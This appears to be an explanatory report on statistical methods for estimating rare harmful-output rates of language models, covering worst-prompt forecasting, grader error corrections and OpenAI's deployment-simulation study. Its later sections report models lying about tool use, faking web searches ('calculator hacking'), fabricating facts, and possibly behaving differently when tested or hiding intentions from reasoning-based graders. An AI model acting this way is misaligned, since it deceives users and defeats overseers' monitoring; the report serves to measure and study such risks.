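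Even an exact value of Q(c) for one prompt may say little about the risk when other people word the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

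A company could estimate a harm rate by drawing prompts at random from real use, estimating Q(c) for each and taking the average. How much importance sampling would help depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose the harm rate is 1 in a million because one prompt in 100,000 leads to harm 10% of the time. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would miss all the dangerous ones about 90% of the time, and estimating Q(c) more accurately for the sampled prompts would not fix that. If every prompt instead carried the same risk of 1 in a million, a handful of prompts would be enough, and importance sampling would save a great deal of work. Real harms probably lie between these extremes, and many are closer to the first.

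### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

If the most dangerous prompts are too rare to appear in a test, the pattern among the worst prompts that did appear may still show how bad the missing ones are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) uses such patterns to forecast risks at a much larger scale than that of the test.

Let T(n) be the probability of harm that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. T(1,000) is therefore roughly the probability for the worst prompt in a sample of 1,000. The forecast assumes that for large n

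−ln T(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this pattern for a wide class of distributions. Taking logarithms again turns it into a straight line, which the team fits to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose −ln T(n) is 16 at n = 100 and 12 at n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75, so the forecast continues like this:

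| Prompts (n) | −ln T(n) | Probability of harm for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

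Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled full answers and searched them for a telltale word. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but the comparison went no further than 10,000 prompts.

The worst prompt's probability is not a harm rate. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts gets one answer:

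1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂) … (1 − Qₙ)

With a million prompts and an average probability of 1 in a million that a prompt produces a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%, while the harm rate is 0.0001%. The chance of at least one matters most when a single failure would be a disaster, and the harm rate matters most when a company needs to know how many users a harm affects.

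Both kinds of forecast assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates, and it closely matched the results for prompts they had held back. But they split their 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every held-back prompt was a rewording of a request they had also tested in other words. Forecasting results for such prompts is much easier than predicting what new users will ask.

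### How to score an estimator

Common measures of error work badly for rare events. Under squared error, an estimate of zero for a true probability of 1 in a million looks almost perfect. Comparing the logarithms of the estimate and the true probability treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally wrong. This is often sensible, but it gives an infinite error when the estimate is zero.

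Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure that avoids both problems. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, their loss is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for overestimates relative to underestimates. For a set of events, the team multiplies each loss by q^(α−2), so that an error of a given factor adds about the same loss whether the event is rare or extremely rare.

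With α at 1.5 and ε negligible, the loss is the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high. Raising α to 2 makes the loss for the low estimate 4.8 times the loss for the high one. The loss is smallest when the estimate equals the true probability, so even a high α gives no reason to exaggerate a known risk.

The choice of α can change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu compared estimators on language models with one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their own method did better than the strongest older method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. For a published safety claim, the heavier penalty on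 underestimates seems right, since a figure that is too low can lead people to rely on a model they should be checking.

An estimator's score should also reflect its error on single runs and its worst misses. Liu and colleagues' 1% error was for an average of 40 runs, but a company would normally publish the result of a single run. On Reichherzer and colleagues' whole-function tasks, importance sampling with ALE's answers had the smallest median error of the three methods compared, a factor of 1.30, but its errors also had the widest spread. Its worst misses came at rates near 1 in 10,000. Scoring an estimator at such low rates takes tens of thousands of plain samples per target, and a developer who tests only on more common failures could easily overlook these misses.

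## How grading errors distort the rate

Most of the calculations so far assume that the grader labels every conversation correctly. But graders make mistakes, and when a harm is rare, mislabeled conversations can outnumber the real cases even if the error rate is tiny.

Two numbers describe these mistakes. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful conversations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of truly harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.04%, and a company's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. On average, 100,000 conversations would divide like this:

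| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 100 | 132 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 99,860 | 99,868 |
| Total | 40 | 99,960 | 100,000 |

The company would report a rate of 0.132%, more than three times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flags would be false. The grader labels 99.9% of conversations correctly, but a grader that called every conversation harmless would be correct on 99.96% of them.

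### Why more conversations don't help

Grading more conversations gives the company a more precise estimate of how often its grader flags one. The table shows Wilson intervals for the expected number of flags at each sample size.

| Conversations graded | Flags | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.018% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.076% to 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 132 | 0.111% to 0.157% |
| 1 million | 1,320 | 0.125% to 0.139% |

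Only the smallest sample gives an interval that includes the true rate of 0.04%.

If p is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the reported rate a is on average

a = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

When a harm is rare, its true rate p is small and 1 − p is almost 1, so the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, adds almost its full value to the reported rate. Missed cases can lower the reported rate by at most p. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's AI grader mainly to avoid false positives. They calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

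The same errors make real changes look smaller. If the true rate doubled to 0.08%, the reported rate would rise from 0.132% to 0.164%, an increase of only 24%.

Asking the grader several times doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had a small AI model choose the better of two answers. The model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but no more accurate.

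### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A company that knows its grader's error rates can work backward from the reported rate. Collecting the terms in p gives

a = (Se + Sp − 1)p + (1 − Sp)

and solving for p gives

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The top line subtracts the expected false flags, and the bottom line scales up the remainder to allow for missed cases. In the example,

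(0.00132 − 0.001) / 0.799 ≈ 0.0004

which is the true rate of 0.04%.

The company has to estimate the grader's error rates from conversations that people have labeled. Suppose it runs the grader on 2,000 conversations that people judged harmless, and the grader wrongly flags two. The estimated specificity is still 99.9%, but the exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.012% to 0.36%. If the false-positive rate is 0.012%, the corrected harm rate is 0.15%. If it is above 0.132%, the corrected harm rate is negative, and the company would have to treat it as zero. The true harm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.15%, and running the grader on another million conversations would hardly narrow that range.

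The correction does produce negative rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to an AI grader that checked whether recommended items were in a catalog. For one film catalog, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

Uncertainty about the grader's specificity also affects claims that a rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into the rate the grader would report if the true rate were exactly at that limit. With the example's error rates, a true rate of 0.1% would be reported as 0.18%. The interval for 132 flags ends at 0.157%, so the company could claim a true rate below 0.1%. But if the false-positive rate is really 0.012%, the converted limit falls to 0.092%, and the same 132 flags contradict the claim.

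### Including the calibration error

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. If n is the number of conversations graded, and people have labeled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful examples to calibrate the grader, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

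In the chatbot example, with 100,000 graded conversations, 2,000 harmless examples and 100 harmful ones, the specificity term makes up about 97% of the variance. With small-sample adjustments, the interval runs from zero to about 0.2%.

The formula also shows how to divide a labeling budget. For accurate graders, Lee and colleagues recommend approximately

m₀/m₁ = (1/a − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

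They suggest first labeling about ten examples of each kind to get rough error rates. In the chatbot example, the rule calls for labeling 54 harmless examples for every harmful one. Minimizing the variance directly gives nearly 200, mainly because the rule uses the reported rate in place of the true one, and the two rates differ threefold here. Either way, most of the labels should go to harmless examples, which are also much easier to find.

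Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives nearly canceled. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, the corrected intervals covered the true win rates at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That width is tolerable for a win rate near 50% but useless for a harm rate near zero.

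The chatbot company could also use the human labels to measure the harm rate directly. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected estimate would be more precise than a direct human count with the same number of labels only if the grader's specificity were above about 99.98%. None of the seven AI graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the equivalent condition, though one did on an easier benchmark.

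### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many AI labels with a few human ones without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random subset of the graded conversations, and the company subtracts the grader's average overcount on that subset:

corrected rate = grader's rate on the large sample − (grader's rate − human rate) on the subset

If the grader flags 13 of 10,000 conversations in the subset and people find 4 harmful ones, the overcount is 0.09 percentage points. Subtracting that from 0.132% gives 0.042%.

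A tuned version gives the grader less influence when it is unreliable:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on the large sample − grader's rate on the subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. In the chatbot example, with a very large graded sample, the best value is about 0.24, almost exactly the share of flags that are correct.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with Rogan-Gladen. They simulated samples of 2,000 items with 1%, 5% or 10% labeled by people, using graders with sensitivities and specificities between 60% and 80%. When both were 60%, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned prediction-powered inference. They then used real human votes on three pairs of chatbots, with 10% of the votes for calibration.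 The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

The simulations covered only true rates between 10% and 90%, so the table applies the same variance formulas to a rare harm, the one in the chatbot example. It shows how many human labels each method needs for a margin of ±20%, assuming that human labels are perfect and that the company can run its grader on as many conversations as it likes.

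| Method | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1 million | 154,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 650,000 | 108,000 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 194,000 | 94,000 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged conversations | 54,000 | 50,000 |

At 99.9% specificity, two of the methods are worse than ignoring the grader, and tuning reduces the number of labels needed by only about a fifth. The last row is the stratified design from the discussion of uneven samples, with the grader as the classifier and the labels split in the best proportions. This design does much better because people check thousands of flags instead of the few that a random subset would contain. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from harmful conversations that the grader missed.

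Even a small version of this design is useful. People could check all 132 flags and find the 32 real cases, which would show that the rate in the sample is at least 0.032%. A random sample of unflagged conversations would give an upper bound, as it did for the low-risk group in the stratified example.

Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if harms are more common in the human-labeled set than in the graded sample. Suppose half of the labeled conversations are harmful because the company collected them to test its grader. If the grader misses a fifth of those, it will appear to undercount harms by about 10 percentage points, and ordinary prediction-powered inference will raise the estimated rate from 0.132% to about 10%. Rogan-Gladen avoids this problem because it measures errors separately among harmful and harmless examples. The advantage that Chen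 and colleagues report for prediction-powered inference therefore applies when the labels come from a random sample, or when the company can weight them as if they did.

### When the grader reports zero

A grader can also miss most of the problems it is meant to catch. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate was supposed to catch bad conversations. In one batch of test conversations, it caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100, it flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

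The Rogan-Gladen formula can't recover the true rate from a gate that never flags anything. When the reported rate a is 0, the numerator is Sp − 1, which is zero or negative. This gate has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so the formula becomes 0/0. The reported rate would be zero whether 1% or 90% of conversations were defective, so it gives no information about the true rate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a count of zero flags can't put an upper bound on the true rate without independent human data. Such data sometimes makes a bound possible. If a company had separately shown that its grader catches at least 20% of harmful conversations, zero flags in 100,000 would put the upper bound at 0.003% ÷ 0.2, or 0.015%. In the coffee study, the grader caught 0 of 23 defects, which is consistent with a sensitivity of zero, so no such bound exists.

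The failure came mostly from how the grading process handled the AI judge's findings, rather than from the judge's ability to notice problems. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, yet the gate passed all 220. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it never used the judge's quality scores. The scoring guide also had no category for defects in order confirmation or the shopping cart, so 113 of 114 notes about them ended up under "brand voice." A company that tested only the judge could have measured a respectable sensitivity and still published a rate of zero, so it needs to test the whole process that produces its figure.

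Human reviewers miss things too. When two people independently read 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. All the corrections above treat human labels as correct. If people wrongly call 0.1% of harmless conversations harmful, their labels inflate low harm rates just as the AI grader's do.

### Error rates from a different population

Correcting a new rate with old calibration data assumes that the grader's error rates haven't changed. Suppose a company measured a false-positive rate of 0.1% on one model, but its next model writes more dark fiction, and the grader wrongly flags 0.15% of its harmless conversations. At the same true rate of 0.04%, the reported rate would be 0.182%. Correcting it with the old false-positive rate would give 0.10%, two and a half times the true rate.

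In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested how much a grader's errors vary. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions, and an automatic grader flagged answers that made unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the grader agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt condition. Some of these rates come from only about 20 negative examples, and a test for differences between them was inconclusive (p = 0.105). The reference labels came from another AI model, not from people.

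Crayton then tried to correct the estimated difference in the rate of unsupported claims between a prompt that insisted the invented thing was real and a neutral prompt. The difference was 11.3 percentage points using the automatic grader's labels and 7.0 when the reference model relabeled the same responses. A Rogan-Gladen correction, based on 48 calibration responses per prompt condition, gave 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The uncorrected figure was too high, but relabeling was more useful than the correction.

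Calibrating on difficult cases causes a similar problem. In Crayton's data for the neutral prompt, 67% of flags were correct in a sample weighted toward hard cases, compared with 96% in the balanced one. Pinterest avoids this mismatch by having people check a random subsample of the items behind each day's estimate. As a rule of thumb, its team applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported rate. In the chatbot example, the false-positive rate is about three quarters of the reported rate.

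### Replacing the grader

A new grader can suddenly change both error rates. Suppose the company graded 100,000 conversations in March and got 132 flags. In June it switched to a grader with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99.8%, and got 232 flags in another 100,000. The reported rate rose by 76%, but a constant true rate of 0.04% would produce both counts.

To compare the two months, the company has to run the new grader on the stored March conversations. If it flags about 232 of those as well, the data give no sign that the harm rate changed. Both figures are still far too high, but the same false-positive rate now applies to both, so it cancels when the company subtracts one from the other:

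change in reported rate = (Se + Sp − 1) × change in true rate

The company can therefore estimate the change in percentage points without knowing the specificity precisely, as long as the grader's error rates are the same for March and June conversations. OpenAI warns in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that its graders, policies and datasets change, so scores from earlier system cards that are not in the update's table are generally not directly comparable with the new ones.

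A newer grader isn't necessarily stricter, or even better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor. The new Gemma model was stricter on a specially built test set, but the difference was much smaller and statistically uncertain on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral model gave a single score to 93% of ordinary proposals, although its written comments still distinguished good ones from bad. Zhang and Yang recommend converting old scores only if the new version ranks the items in the same order, rescoring the items if the order changes, and not using the new version at all if its scores barely vary.

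A provider can also change a grader without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects this by having the current grader repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Since the examples never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. The method caught a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 test runs. Because of the optional stopping problem, a conventional test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

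Li's examples had quality scores, which can reveal a shift with relatively few items, but a fixed set for a rare harm with yes-or-no labels would have to be very large. With 2,000 harmless examples, the company's old grader would raise about two false flags and the new one about four, a difference that could easily be chance. On the stored March sample, the old grader would raise about 100 false flags and the new one about 200. People could then find the cause by reading only the conversations the two graders labeled differently.

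The company should do this while it still has the old grader. During the essay study, a provider restricted access to one of the model versions the researchers were using. If a company keeps only its published rate and not the conversations, it can't regrade them with the new grader, so it can't compare the old and new figures.

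## OpenAI's test of forecast rates against real use

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays old conversations with it, grades the replies and uses the results to forecast how often the model will misbehave in real use. In the study that supplied the GPT-5.4 rates above, Williams and colleagues compared such forecasts with what happened after release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

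Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior nobody has listed yet, and a grader with fixed instructions checks each reply for the known kinds. The forecast is the share of replies the grader flags. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies.

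The method replays only one reply, so it leaves out how users would react to the new model and what would happen next. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in early experiments.

The team tracked 20 harms. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The real conversations came from four models.

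| Model | Dates | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

GPT-5.4 was the main test because OpenAI fixed its forecasts for that model before looking at the real rates. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. The forecast and observed rates both depend on the same AI grader, so a close match shows that the simulation can predict the grader's results, but not that those results are correct.

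### Predicting the direction of change

It is easiest to forecast whether a harm will become more or less common. The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenge set of difficult real conversations. The set covers nine of the harms, which gives 27 cases across three model changes.

In 13 of those cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the challenge set in 7 (54%). In the 14 cases where the real change was smaller, neither did much better than chance. The simulation was correct in 8 and the challenge set in 9. Across all 20 harms, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the larger changes.

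The simulation scored 92% and the challenge set 54% because the simulation was right in five cases where the challenge set was wrong. Three of the five concern extremism. No model failed on any extremism prompt in the challenge set, so the challenge set predicted no change, which the team counted as a wrong answer. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenge set in 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four and the challenge set in two.

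Counting the ties as failures is reasonable, though. The real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and no one could have predicted that increase from a test that every model passes.

### Predicting the rate itself

The team measures error in the forecast rates as a factor. If the real rate is 20 per 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both off by a factor of 2. The team adds half a case to each count, as the Jeffreys prior does, so that a count of zero doesn't make the factor infinite. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median error is a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

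The table shows nine of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 turns. The GPT-5.2 rate is a naive forecast, which assumes that the rate will not change.

| Harm | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.2 rate | Observed GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
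| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The naive forecast did about as well as the simulation overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 harms, and both had a median error of about 1.5. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 harms whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed fairly steady.

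Five of the simulation's forecasts were off by more than a factor of 2, and all five were too low. Underestimates are worse than overestimates for a company deciding whether to release a model.

The largest miss was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast, a gap too large to be due to chance. In roughly 200,000 replayed conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases, and the exact 95% interval for three cases is only 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000.

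For its formal tests, the team scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If q is the observed rate, the loss per conversation for a forecast p is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss is better. For a rare harm, the simulation's loss minus the loss of a naive forecast b is approximately

q ln(b/p) + p − b

For calculator hacking, this is about +0.0006, which favors the naive forecast. For extremism, it is about −0.00001, which favors the simulation. Calculator hacking therefore counts about 40 times as much in the average, partly because it is more common and partly because the simulation's error was so large.

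Averaged over all 20 harms, the simulation's loss was slightly higher than the naive forecast's. To see what chance could produce, the team reversed the signs of the 20 differences in loss in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations were at least as favorable to the simulation as the real result (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that simulation predicts better than assuming the previous model's rate.

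The simulation did better against the challenge set, forecasting 6 of 9 harms more closely (p = 0.047). But the challenge set was a weak baseline here, because the team converted its scores into rates by fitting a line for each harm to the results of just three earlier models. GPT-5.4's perfect score on non-violent wrongdoing, for instance, led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, far below the observed 11.4.

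### Three versions of the results

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

OpenAI then found two mistakes. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts was 74 per 100,000 but should have been 267.7. The calculation that turned challenge-set scores into rates also contained an error. The paper gives the test results for all three versions.

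| Version | Closer than the GPT-5.2 rate | p-value | Closer than the challenge set | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing the real rates | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing them | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

A mistyped rate for fabricated facts had made the simulation look better than the naive forecast on average. With the mistyped previous rate of 74, the naive forecast was off by a factor of 4.4 and the simulation by 2.5. With the correct rate of 267.7, the naive forecast was off by a factor of 1.2. According to the loss formula, this correction raises the simulation's average loss relative to the naive forecast by 0.00011, which accounts for the whole difference between the April and final versions. Sampling more conversations would not have revealed the error.

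Fixing the challenge-set calculation raised the other p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. That is still below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the team says the result should not count as confirmation because they fixed the calculation after seeing the real rates.

The April changes are less of a concern because the team made them without knowing the results, but they do mean that the tested forecasts were partly made after release. They also made the harassment forecast less accurate. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000. The April forecast was 36.5, and the observed rate was 63.4.

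### Errors from the replay system and from changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the replay system doesn't behave like the live product. To separate these causes, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / observed rate = (forecast / own-traffic replay) × (own-traffic replay / observed rate)

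The ratio of the forecast to the own-traffic replay shows the effect of changed traffic, because the model and the replay system are the same in both. The ratio of the own-traffic replay to the observed rate shows the effect of the replay system. The two effects can cancel. If changed traffic halves a forecast and the replay system doubles it, the forecast will match the observed rate despite both errors.

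The replay system caused most of the largest errors. The team calculates that with a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The replay system must therefore have lowered the rate for calculator hacking at least eightfold. The team suspects that the main problem, which it says it has since fixed, was generating replies with different software from the live product.

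Replaying more conversations would not remove either error. As the sample grows, the forecast gets closer to the rate at which the new model misbehaves in old conversations inside the replay system. With 2 million replays instead of 200,000, the interval for calculator hacking would narrow to about 1.2 to 2.4 per 100,000, still far below 35.2.

A company can estimate the replay error before release by replaying the old model and comparing the result with that model's real rate. For harassment, the simulated GPT-5.2 rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio gives 54.4, which is much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5 was. But the adjustment isn't reliable, since it improves four forecasts and makes four worse among the nine harms that the challenge set covers.

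Replays would also mislead if the model recognized them as tests and behaved differently. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test was rare, but more common in real use (0.018%) than in replays (0.007%). A commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum announcement suggested that tool errors and other surprises prompt such reasoning, and that simple replays contain fewer such surprises.

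Tools are the hardest part of a conversation to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions from its own staff.

A judge model was then used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. At first it classified the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of outside services. Replaying GPT-5.4 in these sessions also gave misbehavior rates similar to the real rates.

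### Variation from week to week

Rates can change even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues calculated weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out weeks with unusually small samples. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Changes of model made the bigger difference only among the harms that varied most.

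Changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation, because OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods. Chance must also account for some of it. The GPT-5 sample averages about 14,000 conversations a week, so a harm with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about 1.4 times a week. Finding none one week and three the next would not be surprising.

The 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations give a precise rate for two weeks in March, but the rate in April may differ. The forecasts drew on about seven weeks of GPT-5.2 traffic, and the team now thinks that using only the most recent conversations might have been better. The replayed traffic would then be more similar to GPT-5.4's, but having fewer conversations would increase sampling error, especially for the rarest harms.

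### How common a new harm must be for the audit to find it

The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior above a certain rate. To set that rate, it assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there would be at most 10 new kinds. It accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them.

Shared equally among the 10 kinds, that 5% leaves each with a 0.5% chance of being missed. The threshold is the lowest rate θ for which

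P(fewer than 10 occurrences in n items) ≤ 0.05/10

With n = 700,000, the number of occurrences follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, with a mean of 700,000 × θ.

| True rate | Expected occurrences | Chance of fewer than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0014% | 10 | 46% |
| 0.0021% | 15 | 7% |
| 0.0029% | 20 | 0.5% |

A new harm must therefore reach a rate of about 0.0029%, or 1 in 35,000, for the audit to find it reliably. A harm at that rate across all 18 billion messages that people sent to ChatGPT each week in mid-2025 would appear in about 500,000 of them.

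Ten times as many conversations would lower the threshold to 0.00029%. Before release, however, the team had only about 200,000 conversations to replay, which would give a threshold of 0.01% under the same rule. OpenAI's summary gives a lower limit of 1 in 200,000 messages, below which the method can't be expected to measure behavior. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time.

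The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The strength of this result depends on the assumption of perfect recall, which is that the audit never misses a kind of misbehavior that appears 10 times. The evidence for that assumption is a single case, identified in hindsight, in which the audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was relatively common.

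If the audit detected only half of all occurrences and still needed to detect 10, the threshold would double to 0.0057%. If it could not detect some kind of misbehavior, no sample would be large enough. That could happen with deception. The graders often detect it by reading the model's written reasoning, and a future model might leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

### Public conversations as a substitute

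Outside testers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a given harm 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a comparison.

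*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 harms, and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. With errors that large, predictions from WildChat can usually show whether a harm occurs once in 1,000 turns or once in 100,000, but not whether its rate has doubled.

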